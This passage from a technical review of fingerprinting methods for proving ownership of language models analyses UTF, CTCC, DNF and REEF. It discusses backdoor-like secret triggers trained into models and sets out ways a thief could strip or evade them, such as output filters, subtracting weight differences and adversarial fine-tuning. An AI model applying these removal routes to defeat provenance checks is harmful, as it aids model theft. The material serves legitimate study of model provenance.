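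Cai and colleagues drew these strings uniformly from the whole vocabulary and gave them the same range of lengths as the trigger, assuming that an attacker knows roughly how long it is. About 77% of random 13-token strings contain no token from the top 2%, so the 28 successes probably came mostly from strings that shared no token with the trigger. A harder test would use inputs closer to the trigger, such as other strings of under-trained tokens, the trigger with one token missing, or the same tokens in another order. Cai and colleagues tried none of these, and the false-activation rate on them could be much higher than 5.6%. The 0% rate on AmberChat and Gemma doesn't indicate how often these closer inputs would activate the fingerprint either.

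The choice of test strings also biases the comparison in the table. They are the same kind of string as the trigger in the version with random tokens, but a different kind from the trigger in UTF. The gap between 92.6% and 5.6% on Llama-2-7B-chat is therefore at least partly due to how similar the test strings were to each trigger. A fair comparison would have tested UTF on strings made from its own pool of candidates.

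Something similar probably happened with Instructional Fingerprinting. Cai and colleagues gave each test input the same form as the real trigger, which for this method presumably means random tokens inside the dialogue template. If so, the 65.6% suggests that the model had learned to respond to the template regardless of the secret. This is a problem if a thief knows the template, which is public. It matters much less in normal use, and other measurements of the same method are far lower. *CTCC* reports a false-activation rate of 2.4% on open-domain dialogue and instructions.

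Jiashu Xu's team tested near-triggers, which were new secrets of the same kind as the real ones. With the adapter attached, 9.2% of them triggered the response, and without it none did. The team tested the dialogue version on twelve models that it had fine-tuned further. Eight never responded to a near-trigger and two did so 0.9% of the time, but the two Llama 2 models fine-tuned on the Dolly data set responded to 19.6% and 35.7%. None of the twelve gave the response to ordinary instructions. The team also had four fingerprinted models write 2,000 texts each from an empty prompt, to see if they would reveal the response. It appeared in one of the 8,000 texts, in a passage explaining what the Japanese word means.

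These results are hard to reconcile with the survey by Xu, Yue and colleagues, which classes both methods as memorised triggers that work only when the model receives the entire sequence. The models seem to have learned a broader rule, closer to "answer strange input with this string". UTF's training data contains no strange string with a different answer, so it does not train them to follow a narrower rule.

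*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a version of Instructional Fingerprinting that addresses this problem. Its training set includes negative samples, which look like triggers but have other answers, so the model has to learn to tell them apart. UTF could do the same by adding other strings of under-trained tokens with harmless replies, but this would lengthen the training, and short training is one of UTF's advantages.

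### One pair, four models

UTF was tested with only one pair per model, so its 100% success rate in all four models amounts to four successes in four attempts. Even if the four were a random sample of models, a true success rate as low as 47% would produce that result one time in twenty. With a single pair, it is also impossible to see a fingerprint weakening gradually, and the owner has no spare if the pair fails. The success does not depend on the decoding method, since Cai and colleagues got 100% with both greedy decoding and random sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

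Later work makes the success rate more convincing. In *Fingerprint Vector*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the official code for UTF and Instructional Fingerprinting on base models from six families: Llama 2, Mistral, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3. UTF reached 100% on every model. Instructional Fingerprinting reached 87.5% on Llama 2, which is consistent with seven of eight triggers working, and 100% on the rest. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek model can reason at length before they answer, and the fingerprints worked with this mode on or off.

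Their own proposal is a way to fingerprint many models for the price of one. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the original model and $\theta_{FP}$ for its weights after fingerprinting, the fingerprint vector is the difference

$$\tau = \theta_{FP} - \theta.$$

The owner adds $\tau$ to the weights of any other model that descends from the same base and has the same architecture. With UTF, this gave a 100% success rate on all eight Llama 2 descendants tested, though none of them had gone through fingerprint training. Instructional Fingerprinting had a success rate of at least 87.5% on seven of them and 62.5% on the eighth, Tulu. Anyone who has both the clean and the fingerprinted version of a base model can also compute $\tau$ and subtract it to remove the fingerprint, so an owner who relies on this kind of fingerprint should never publish the clean weights.

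### Cost and harm

Training UTF took between 6 and 26 minutes, depending on the model. Cai and colleagues report a saving of up to 76% over Instructional Fingerprinting, the figure for Llama-2-7B-chat (6 minutes instead of 25), though the saving was 80% on Vicuna and 48% on Gemma. The saving comes from leaving out the regularisation samples, not from the under-trained tokens, since the versions with random tokens and with older-style secrets took exactly as long. Jiashu Xu's team reported less than a minute for a model of 13 billion parameters on one A100 processor, so the 25 to 50 minutes that Cai and colleagues measured for Instructional Fingerprinting may depend on the settings they chose. Even half an hour is very little compared with the time it takes to train a language model.

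To check for harm, Cai and colleagues tested the models on two benchmarks without giving them worked examples. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, which a model can guess only by following the whole passage, and SciQ consists of science exam questions. They show the accuracies in a chart and describe the change from the original models as minimal. Both benchmarks call for very short answers, so a model could do well on them and still have become worse at long replies, program code or conversation, and all four models are meant for conversation. Jiashu Xu's team used 24 tasks, and the average score of the models it had fingerprinted with the dialogue template rose slightly, probably because the regularisation samples gave them practice in following instructions. UTF has no such samples to offset any harm.

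### The limits that Cai and colleagues state

Cai and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test larger models such as Llama-3-70B. The reruns in *Fingerprint Vector* only go up to 8 billion parameters. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), which uses Instructional Fingerprinting as its example of a gibberish trigger, covers models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. A larger model might memorise the pair more easily, but nobody has shown this for UTF.

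Their other concern is that UTF is now public, so a thief can rank the vocabulary and search for the trigger among the top 2% of tokens. The 639 candidates of Llama 2 7B form about $7\times10^{30}$ possible strings of 11 tokens, and even more longer strings, which is too many to search for the exact trigger. But the thief doesn't need the exact trigger, because any string that brings out the response reveals what to block. On Llama-2-7B-chat, one in 18 random strings from the full vocabulary did so, and a thief who draws from the right 2% may need fewer attempts. Cai and colleagues found that further fine-tuning did not remove the fingerprint, but a filter that deletes the response's five tokens from the model's answers would defeat a black-box test without any training.

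## Training a fingerprint into a multi-turn dialogue

A filter can catch UTF's trigger by looking at a single message, because the message is gibberish. *CTCC*, published in September 2025, uses two messages that are each an ordinary sentence, and the model should give its target response only when the later one contradicts the earlier one.

### Hiding a trigger in the conversation history

A chat model receives the whole conversation again at every turn. Its input at turn $i$ is

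$$h_i = (x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}, y_{i-1}, x_i),$$

where each $x$ is a message from the user and each $y$ a reply from the model. Since the next reply can depend on any part of this history, an owner can spread a trigger over several messages.

The simplest way to train a fingerprint into a multi-turn dialogue is to split a secret string across several messages, so that the model gives the fingerprint response only after it has received every piece. *CTCC* argues that such triggers are often as fragile and as easy to detect as those in a single message. A filter can still spot an odd token in any message, and deleting one piece may disable the trigger.

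A trigger based on how two messages relate in meaning doesn't need an odd token that someone could find. In the paper's example, a user writes "I don't like drinking water" and later "I drank three bottles of water today". A perplexity filter would probably let both sentences through, and only comparing them would show anything unusual. An owner could also use other relations, such as one statement implying another, but the team tested only contradictions.

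Three members of the team had worked on InSty (2025), an earlier multi-turn method. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) groups InSty with UTF and Instructional Fingerprinting as methods that deliberately overfit a model to handcrafted trigger-response pairs. CTCC is instead meant to teach the model a general rule, so that it also responds to contradictions it has never seen.

### The three training sets

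The team trained each model on 2,000 dialogues, most simply with two user messages each:

- The trigger set has 500 dialogues in which the second message contradicts the first. The correct reply is always the same target response, $T$.
- The suppression set has 500 dialogues that open in the same way but continue consistently. After "I don't like drinking water", the user might write "I usually have tea instead" (an invented example). The correct reply is an ordinary answer.
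- The normal set has 1,000 conversations without contradictions, drawn from areas such as customer support, technical questions and casual chat. They also have ordinary replies.

A model trained on the trigger set alone could get a perfect score by answering $T$ to everything. The normal set prevents that, but the model could still learn to answer $T$ after any opening that resembles "I don't like drinking water". The suppression set prevents this too, because the same opening leads to $T$ in one dialogue and to an ordinary answer in another. UTF's training data has no equivalent set.

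Training uses LoRA. With $\theta$ for the original weights and $W_{\text{lora}}$ for the added matrices, the loss is the usual one for fine-tuning, summed over all three sets:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(h,y)} \log p(y \mid h;\ \theta + W_{\text{lora}}).$$

The training loss has no special term for the fingerprint, so the model learns when to give $T$ only from the contrast between the sets. Twelve passes through the data took about an hour per model on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

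In the two-message version, the model could still learn when to give the fingerprint response without comparing the messages. The training data never places a compatible opening before a contradicting message from the trigger set, such as "I love water" before "I drank three bottles of water today". If the contradicting messages share a feature, for example if they often report a surprising act, the model could respond to that feature alone. The team could have tested this by changing only the opening message, but reported no such test.

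### Success on seen and unseen contradictions

The test used 48 trigger dialogues from the training set and 47 new ones. Every fingerprinted model answered all of them with $T$, and the same models without the fingerprint never gave $T$. The table also gives average scores on standard benchmarks before and after fingerprinting, using 19 tasks for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and 17 for Qwen2.5-14B.

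| Model and version | Triggers that worked | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, two messages | 100% | 0.536 | 0.541 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, two messages | 100% | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| Llama 3 8B, two messages | 100% | 0.574 | 0.576 |
| Llama 2 7B, three messages | 100% | 0.536 | 0.552 |
| Llama 2 7B, all weights trained | 100% | 0.536 | 0.505 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 0.635 | 0.648 |

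Testing 47 new triggers gives much better evidence than UTF's single pair per model. All 47 worked, so the true success rate on triggers of this kind is probably at least 94%.

Some scores fell even though the averages stayed stable. Llama 3 dropped from 0.688 to 0.634 on one version of LAMBADA and from 0.778 to 0.723 on a set of easy science questions, but gains on other tasks offset these losses. Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 0.342 to 0.215 on a reading task, and its results leave out LAMBADA. Training all the weights clearly did more damage than LoRA. The tasks don't include conversations in which a user changes their mind, where this fingerprint would be most likely to cause trouble.

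In the three-message version, the third message contradicts the first. The suppression set also includes dialogues where the second message contradicts the first, or the third contradicts the second. This makes it much harder for the model to rely on the last message alone, because some contradicting last messages are now paired with ordinary replies. Randomly replacing the middle message, five times for each test dialogue, never stopped the trigger from working.

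The models seem to have learned a general pattern, but they also memorised particular dialogues. After further fine-tuning on ShareGPT, a set of chat conversations, the fingerprinted Mistral model still responded to 44 of the 48 trained triggers but only 30 of the 47 new ones. Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed smaller gaps in the same direction. If the models had learned only the general pattern, further training should have reduced their responses to both groups about equally. An owner who keeps the original triggers therefore has a better chance of detecting the fingerprint than one who has to write new triggers.

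The contradictions in CTCC's test may also be unusually easy to detect. In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026) collected subtler ones, such as a user who asks for a family trip and then adds a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. They asked 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to classify the dialogues, and the models recognised 25% of the conflicts on average. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,487 examples brought its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, to 79.5%. CTCC got perfect results from older models with a similar amount of data, so its contradictions are probably blunt, or its dialogues share some other cue. If an owner writes subtler triggers, some of them will probably fail.

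### What the false-activation tests measure

*CTCC* reports no false activations in any of its tests. If a model gives $T$ to none of $n$ independent inputs, the true rate of false activations is below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$, with 95% confidence. One test used 200 natural multi-turn prompts, so the rate on similar inputs could still be about 1.5%. Another used 5,000 samples from the Dolly data set, which lowers the limit to 0.06%.

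The Dolly result is less relevant than its size suggests, because Dolly consists of single instructions with their answers and the paper describes no step that joined them into conversations. A single message has no earlier one to contradict, so the model never had to apply the rule. The test does show that ordinary instructions don't set off the fingerprint, which matters because the paper reports a rate of up to 10% for Chain & Hash.

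The suppression dialogues are a harder test because they resemble the triggers. Each model was given 100 of them and never output $T$. But half came from the training set, and with only 50 new ones, the true rate of $T$ on unseen dialogues of this kind could be as high as 5.8%.

The paper also makes a theoretical argument. A conversation with $i$ user messages contains $i(i-1)/2$ pairs of messages. If a contradiction is equally likely to fall on any pair, the probability that it falls on the pair the fingerprint uses is

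$$p = \frac{2}{i(i-1)}.$$

This probability is 1/6 at turn four and 1 at turn two, where there is only one pair, although the team calls it vanishingly small. The main experiments all use the first two messages, so position gives no protection in the version the team tested most.

The formula also assumes that a contradiction has occurred, which is more likely in longer conversations because they have more pairs. If each pair has the same small probability $q$ of being contradictory, a conversation contains $q\,i(i-1)/2$ contradictions on average. Multiplying by $p$ gives $q$ again, so the expected number of contradictions in the pair that matters doesn't fall as the conversation gets longer.

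The fingerprint may also activate regardless of where the contradiction appears in the dialogue. The two-message training set has no examples that pair a contradiction elsewhere in the dialogue with an ordinary reply, so it doesn't train the model to ignore such contradictions. The three-message version includes these examples, but the paper gives no false-activation rate for that version, for Qwen2.5-14B, or for the model with all weights trained.

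### How often people contradict themselves

With CTCC, false activations in real use depend mainly on how often users contradict themselves by accident. The better the model has learned the rule, the more reliably it will give $T$ to these users. If one conversation in 10,000 had such a contradiction in its first two messages, a service with a million conversations a day would show the secret response about 100 times daily. This could make the response public, though it would not cause a false match.

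There is little evidence on how often conflicts between turns occur naturally. Wang and colleagues selected the 152 conversations most suitable for studying conflicts from 4,000 in WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT. Two annotators compared the last user message in each with what came before. A few users had openly revised a request, but the annotators could not reliably identify any hidden conflicts. Zero out of 152 implies a rate below about 2%, which is no lower than CTCC's own upper limit from 200 dialogues.

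Wang and colleagues also excluded casual chat and general questions, keeping tasks such as writing, coding and planning. Casual chat is the most relevant kind of conversation here because people are much more likely to mention what they like to drink in it. Wang and colleagues' definition concerned conflicting requirements, whereas CTCC's example is a conflict between a stated preference and a reported action.

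Users often revise their requests. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that 26.5% of all user messages in WildChat conversations, and more than a third of those after the opening message, retried a request with feedback on the previous answer. Many of these probably only ask for a shorter or clearer answer, but a user who asks for a formal letter and then a casual one comes close to contradicting themselves. It is unknown whether this would trigger the fingerprint in CTCC's model. An owner could reduce the risk by adding such revisions to the suppression set.

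### When a trigger or the rule leaks

If a thief blocks a CTCC trigger that has become public, the owner can write another contradiction to use as a trigger. The 47 new triggers suggest that this works on an unmodified model. The owner has a practically unlimited supply of triggers to use against a thief who has only a list of known ones.

But every new trigger produces the same response, $T$. A public demonstration reveals both the trigger and $T$, and a thief can then delete $T$ from the model's answers to any input. Chain & Hash largely avoids this problem because its hash usually gives each trigger a different response.

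The rule can leak too. A reader who sees the two messages about water can easily guess why they belong together, and the published paper already includes one such example. A simple rule is also easier for an outsider to discover when the model has learned it well. The fingerprinted models responded to every contradiction in the test, so a thief who suspects CTCC may need only a few attempts to find $T$.

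A thief could also block contradictions at the input. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020) presents a detector for chatbots that contradict themselves, and its scores agreed well with human judgements. The thief could adapt such a detector to users' messages, or train a small model as Wang and colleagues did. When it finds a contradiction, the system could remove the earlier message from the history, which would destroy the trigger but still let the user get an answer. Ordinary users would sometimes lose context, but this would do little harm to the thief's service if contradictions are rare.

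The thief can also try to train the rule away by generating hundreds of contradictory dialogues with ordinary replies and fine-tuning the model on them, without knowing any of the owner's triggers. If 500 examples are enough for the model to learn the general rule, a similar number may be enough for it to unlearn the rule. The team did not try this and says it has yet to test CTCC against dedicated removal methods. An owner could choose a less obvious relation than contradiction, but that would probably be harder for the model to learn.

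### Nesting one condition inside another

*DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also makes the response depend on a combination of conditions, but puts both in a single message. The outer condition is a style, either program code or Shakespearean English, and the inner one is a small change within that style. In the code version, a variable gets a name such as "fp_D98904", and in the Shakespearean version, certain words replace others. When a message meets both conditions, the model answers "I AM A LIVE".

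The training data has four parts: messages with both conditions, with the style alone, with the inner change alone, and with neither. Only the messages with both get the secret response. This design is more complete than CTCC's two-message version because the model sees each condition separately with an ordinary answer, so neither condition alone is a sufficient cue. Each version uses 3,000 examples, of which 2,000 are normal.

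In Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Falcon3 7B Instruct, the fingerprint responded to every trigger, both those in the training data and new ones with the same structure but different words. Xu, Zhao and colleagues also sent 10,000 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and got three false activations, so the true rate on such prompts is probably less than 0.08%. Unlike the Dolly test of CTCC, this test used inputs of the right form, since DNF needs only one message. But few ordinary instructions are likely to be in Shakespearean English or contain a strangely named variable. Separate rates for messages that meet just one of the conditions would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't give them.

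Real users should trigger DNF by accident less often than CTCC. People often send code to chatbots but hardly ever name a variable "fp_D98904", whereas they can contradict themselves in natural language. However, the name looks like a secret marker, so an inspector who finds it in a leaked trigger knows what to search for. In this respect, the code version is closer to a memorised keyword than to a rule about meaning. DNF also has the same weakness as CTCC after a leak, because all its triggers share one response.

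### Fingerprints without a fixed response

Several other methods avoid the single secret response. Xu, Han and Xing fine-tune a model on 100 ordinary texts, such as news articles, and later test whether a suspect model has memorised them. They compare the probability the model gives each text with those it gives slightly reworded versions, and use a separate model trained on similar texts to correct for common wording. In four models, 97% to 100% of the fingerprint texts passed, at a threshold that let through at most 5% of new texts. The method doesn't rely on a strange answer that a user could trigger by accident or a thief could filter out. But the owner needs the model's token probabilities, so the test doesn't work through an interface that returns only text.

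*KinGuard* (2026) teaches the model private stories about family relationships, and the owner tests a suspect model by asking about them. A leaked question reveals only part of this knowledge, and other questions can have different answers, so a thief can't block all the answers by deleting one phrase. As with CTCC, the owner can ask new questions, but an ordinary user is less likely to ask one by accident than with CTCC, because the questions are about private stories rather than a relation that occurs in everyday conversation.

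*The Shape of Ownership* moves further away from triggers with PROSE, a method that trains a model to organise its conclusions in characteristic ways when it answers questions in a chosen field. The owner sends many natural questions and counts how often these patterns appear. PROSE identified the fingerprinted model in all 57 combinations of model and test condition, and did not flag any of the unfingerprinted models tested. Because no single answer proves ownership, an accidental match in one conversation matters much less than it does with CTCC. However, the owner has to send more queries and needs a statistical threshold for how often the patterns must appear.

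## Comparing two models by their internal representations

REEF, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2024, trains nothing into a model, so there is no trigger that could leak or that a filter could catch. But it requires white-box access, because the tester has to record both models' hidden states.

### A classifier that still works on derived models

Zhang and colleagues first trained a small classifier to tell true answers from false ones using only the hidden states of Llama 2 7B at layer 18. The training texts came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Each question was joined to a true answer in one text and a false answer in another. They then applied the classifier, unchanged, to the layer-18 hidden states of other models.

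The linear version of the classifier was right 80% of the time on Llama 2 7B itself. It scored 74% to 76% on four derived models and 45% to 51% on four unrelated ones, where guessing would give 50%. (The paper rounds the result for derived models up to about 80%, which fits the same experiment with Llama 2 13B better.)

The classifier learns how much weight to give each of the 4,096 positions in a hidden state. Separate training gives these positions different roles, so weights learned on Llama 2 are useless for Mistral 7B. Mistral's hidden states could still carry information about truth, despite the classifier's score of 50%. Fine-tuning mostly preserves the roles. The classifier therefore detects a shared coordinate system, which two separately trained models wouldn't be expected to have.

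The classifier therefore provides good evidence of descent, but it is easy to defeat. The pruned Sheared-LLaMA models have shorter hidden states, so the classifier can't take them as input. A thief could also shuffle the 4,096 positions in the hidden state and rearrange the surrounding weights to match. The model would give the same answers, but the classifier would do no better than chance.

### Centered kernel alignment

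REEF avoids both problems by ignoring the coordinates. It uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) adapted for neural networks. CKA measures how similar each pair of texts is in one model's internal representations, does the same for the other model, and then compares the two patterns.

1. Run the same 200 TruthfulQA items through both models and record one hidden state per item at a chosen layer. This gives a matrix $X$ for the suspect model and $Y$ for the source model, each with $m = 200$ rows. The numbers of columns may differ.
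2. Multiply each matrix by its own transpose to get the Gram matrices $K_X = XX^\top$ and $K_Y = YY^\top$. Both are 200 by 200, whatever the length of the hidden states, and each entry measures the similarity of two items.
3. Centre both with $H = I - \frac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which removes whatever all the hidden states have in common.
4. Compute

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,X)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y)}}, \qquad \mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Y H)}{(m-1)^2}.$$

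HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, multiplies the matching entries of the two centred Gram matrices and adds up the products. CKA is the cosine of the angle between those matrices when each is treated as one long list of numbers. It is 1 when the matrices are identical up to an overall scale, and 0 when their entries are uncorrelated.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a nonlinear measure of similarity, the RBF kernel, in step 2. The results were much the same, so they kept the faster linear version.

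A small example can be worked by hand. Suppose there are three items, and the suspect model has two numbers per hidden state and the source model only one:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ -1 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ -1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every column already adds up to zero, so centring changes nothing. The Gram matrices are

$$K_X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1\\ 0 & 1 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0\\ -1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

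The products of matching entries add up to 2. The squared entries add up to 10 for $K_X$ and 4 for $K_Y$. The factor $(m-1)^2$ cancels, so the score is $2/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.32. The score is low because the first two items are opposites in $Y$ but unrelated in $X$.

### Which changes leave the score alone

Swapping the two columns of $X$ gives the rows $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Their Gram matrix is the same as before, and so is the score. This holds for any reordering, because a permutation matrix $P$ satisfies $PP^\top = I$ and therefore

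$$(XP)(XP)^\top = XPP^\top X^\top = XX^\top.$$

Rotations satisfy the same condition, so they don't change the score either. Multiplying all of $X$ by 3 multiplies every entry of $K_X$ by 9. This multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the score by 9, so the score is still $18/\sqrt{810 \times 4} \approx 0.32$.

Zhang and colleagues call this second property invariance to "column-wise scaling", but their proof covers only multiplying every column by the same constant. Doubling only the first column of $X$ lowers the score in the example from 0.32 to 0.29. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) likewise reports that rotations and uniform scaling do not affect CKA, but other invertible linear changes can.

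How the tester prepares the data determines which changes to a model's representations affect its REEF score. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) reproduced REEF using the hidden state of each item's last token, and first divided every column by its standard deviation, which they describe as REEF's own convention. With this step, rescaling a single column no longer affects the score, but a rotation now does, because it mixes the columns and changes how much each one varies. Anyone who reports a REEF score should therefore say whether they standardised the columns.

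### Scores for derived and unrelated models

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with six derived models and six unrelated ones. Across the layers, the average similarity to Llama 2 7B was 0.9585 for the derived models and 0.2361 for the unrelated ones. At layer 18 alone, the averages were 0.9973 and 0.2223, so they used only that layer from then on.

The number of items affects the scores of unrelated models more than those of derived ones. With only two items, any two models score exactly 1, because centring leaves only one possible pattern. As the researchers added items, the scores of derived models stayed close to 1, while those of unrelated models such as Mistral 7B fell and settled below 0.2 after 200 to 300 items. The gap between the two groups also depended on the text used. It was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a set of statements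 about minority groups. TruthfulQA gave the best result of the five data sets they tried, so the 0.8 gap somewhat overstates how well the method separates models on other text.

They then compared REEF with three other methods. PCS puts all of a model's weights in one list and takes the cosine between two models' lists. ICS takes the cosine between combinations of weights that simple reshuffling should not affect. The logit method compares the spaces that contain the two models' output scores. All the models in the table descend from Llama 2 7B.

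| Derived model | Further training | PCS | ICS | Logits | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7b | 5 million tokens | 0.9979 | 0.9952 | 0.9999 | 0.9950 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7b | 370 million | 0.9985 | 0.9949 | 0.9999 | 0.9985 |
| WizardMath-7b | 1.8 billion | 0.0250 | 0.9994 | 0.9999 | 0.9979 |
| Chinese-Llama-2-7b | 13 billion | 0.0127 | 0.4996 | 0.7033 | 0.9974 |
| Code Llama 7B | 500 billion | 0.0105 | 0.2550 | 0.7833 | 0.9947 |
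| Llemma 7B | 700 billion | 0.0098 | 0.2257 | 0.6367 | 0.9962 |

REEF's scores hardly change, even for Llemma, whose further training was about a third as long as Llama 2's original training. This is the paper's most impressive result, and an owner would want this stability from a fingerprint.

The comparison is less fair to the older methods than it looks. PCS, the cosine similarity of all the weights, drops sharply from Vicuna to WizardMath, which scores only 0.0250. That score is hard to believe when WizardMath still gets 0.9994 on ICS, which uses the weights of the last two layers. A change in vocabulary size may be the cause. Adding a single token to the embedding table would shift every later number in the list of weights, so PCS would compare weights that don't correspond.

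The paper also uses the same cutoffs for every method, counting scores above 0.8 as high and scores below 0.5 as low. Llemma's ICS of 0.2257 therefore counts as low, though it would be a clear detection if unrelated models scored near zero. *SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested REEF and HuRef, the method behind ICS, on derivatives of six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Both methods separated derived models from independent ones almost perfectly.

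The 2025 conference version of the REEF paper adds tests on derivatives of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. REEF scored between 0.93 and 0.96 on two fine-tuned and two merged models, but ICS scored higher on all four. REEF scored clearly higher only on the pruned models, with 0.98 and 0.99 against 0.76 and 0.64 for ICS.

In the permutation test, REEF scored exactly 1, as it mathematically must. The logit method fell to 0, which is surprising because a permutation that preserves a model's answers also preserves its logits. The researchers applied the permutation directly to weight matrices and representations, so the altered versions may not have been working models. ICS fell to 0.19 for Llama 2 but stayed above 0.98 for Mistral and Qwen1.5.

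### Pruning, and three scores that appear twice

The ability to compare hidden states of different lengths is useful when a model has been pruned. *FNF* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes REEF as the only publicly available method that could compare models with mismatched dimensions.

REEF scored 0.9368, 0.9676 and 0.9710 for three Sheared-LLaMA models with 1.3 billion parameters, some of which had further training after pruning. PCS gave 0 for all three and ICS between 0.35 and 0.49, while the logit method gave at least 0.9967. REEF also kept working when the researchers removed up to 90% of the parameters in some blocks or up to 27 layers, without any repair training. Some of these models predicted text so poorly that a thief would have little reason to use them.

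For the three versions with 2.7 billion parameters, the paper gives 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991. The same three numbers appear, in the same order, as the scores between FuseChat-7B and three much larger models that were fused to make it: InternLM2-chat-20B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen1.5-chat-72B. Independent measurements would not all match to four decimal places, so one set is almost certainly a copying error. The 2025 version repeats it.

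The FuseChat figures are the more doubtful set. A score of 0.9991 between a 7-billion-parameter model and one ten times its size would be higher than REEF's score for Llama 2 7B and its derivative Llemma. If the numbers belong to the pruned models, the statement that all Sheared-LLaMA models score above 0.92 still holds, but the paper's claim that REEF alone could trace FuseChat to its sources would have no supporting data. It's best not to rely on either set until the paper is corrected.

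### Fused models and separately trained twins

FuseLLM-7B combines three separately trained models: Llama 2 7B, OpenLLaMA 7B and MPT-7B. Its developers merged the models' predictions rather than their weights. FuseLLM-7B's REEF similarity scores are 0.9996 with Llama 2, 0.6713 with OpenLLaMA and 0.6200 with MPT. Zhang and colleagues count all three as correct identifications.

The geometry of CKA makes the two lower scores much less informative. A score of 0.9996 corresponds to an angle of only 1.6 degrees between FuseLLM and Llama 2, so their angles to any third model can differ by at most 1.6 degrees. If all the comparisons used the same texts and layers, Llama 2 itself must score between 0.60 and 0.64 with MPT, and between 0.65 and 0.69 with OpenLLaMA. An unmodified copy of Llama 2 would then have been identified as a descendant of both.

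This also conflicts with the main experiment, where all six unrelated models, including MPT, scored below 0.5 when compared with Llama 2. Either the settings differed or one of the figures is wrong.

In the 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues tested more directly how similar separately trained models can be. They trained their own version of 1.5-Pints, a small model, from scratch on its public training data, using a different data order and different settings, and then fine-tuned it in two stages. Across four layers, the final model scored 0.988 to 0.998 with its own earlier stage and 0.760 to 0.793 with the original 1.5-Pints, with which it shared data but no weights.

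The researchers considered this reassuring because the true parent scored clearly higher. But a tester who has only the original 1.5-Pints for comparison would see a score of almost 0.8, well above the 0.62 that counted as a successful identification for FuseLLM. To exclude the separately trained twin, the tester would have to set the threshold at about 0.8, and the test would then identify only Llama 2 as a parent of FuseLLM.

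CKA is meant to detect similarity between separately trained networks. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* reports that the 2019 paper on CKA criticised several older measures for missing the similarity between networks that differed only in their random starting values. Detecting this similarity helps researchers study what networks learn in common, but an ownership test has to ignore it. REEF discards the coordinates, and with them the evidence that made the original classifier so specific to one line of descent. Later studies have also found high scores between unrelated models.

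### An independent reproduction

Zeng and colleagues tested REEF on 34 open models, 22 of which have a publicly documented direct parent. For each of the 22, they ranked up to 19 candidate parents by CKA score. The true parent came first in 15 cases and in the top three in 21. A randomly chosen pair of a model and its direct parent scored higher than a randomly chosen pair from different model families about 97% of the time (AUC 0.968).

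REEF was the best of the four published methods they reproduced, though their own new method ranked the true parent first every time. REEF is designed to find the root of a family rather than the exact parent, and the 2025 version lists tracing several generations as future work. The AUC is therefore the fairer figure, and it is good but shows a less clear separation than the original gap between 0.96 and 0.24.

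Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version scored only 0.816, which is particularly worrying because the separately trained 1.5-Pints models reached a similar score. Standardising the columns may have contributed to the low score, because it gives weakly varying positions as much influence as strongly varying ones. If so, a threshold taken from one version of REEF may be wrong for another.

### Training a model to look different

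A thief who knows about REEF could fine-tune a stolen model to change its representations. Zhang and colleagues tried this on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, using LoRA and a data set of restaurant descriptions. They trained it on

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{custom}},$$

where $L_{\text{custom}}$ is the CKA similarity between the original and the altered model, and $\lambda$ ranged from 0.5 to 3. This failed to lower the similarity. When they dropped the task and trained only for dissimilarity, the representations did move apart, but the model was ruined and answered everything with strings such as "and and and and". The 2025 version adds a second loss, which pushes the outputs apart by another measure of distance, and reports the same outcome.

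They conclude that malicious developers cannot escape REEF in this way. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because its loss compared the two models' logits, not their hidden states. Logits determine which words a model writes, so a model forced to have very different logits will write nonsense. REEF instead compares hidden states from a layer in the middle of the model. The experiment did not test a better attack, which would push apart the hidden states at that layer while holding the logits fixed. The definition of CKA does not rule out such an attack, because a coordinate of the hidden state that varies strongly from text to text can dominate the Gram matrix even if later layers make little use of it.

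The result therefore holds for one small model and one kind of loss.

### Writing a signature into hidden states

REEF's evidence is a degree of similarity, which could always be a coincidence. Before releasing a model, its owner can instead write a signature into the hidden states. Unlike REEF, this method injects a fingerprint, but it needs no secret response. SEAL, by Dai and colleagues, hides a string of bits, 64 by default, in the hidden states for facts the model has already learned.

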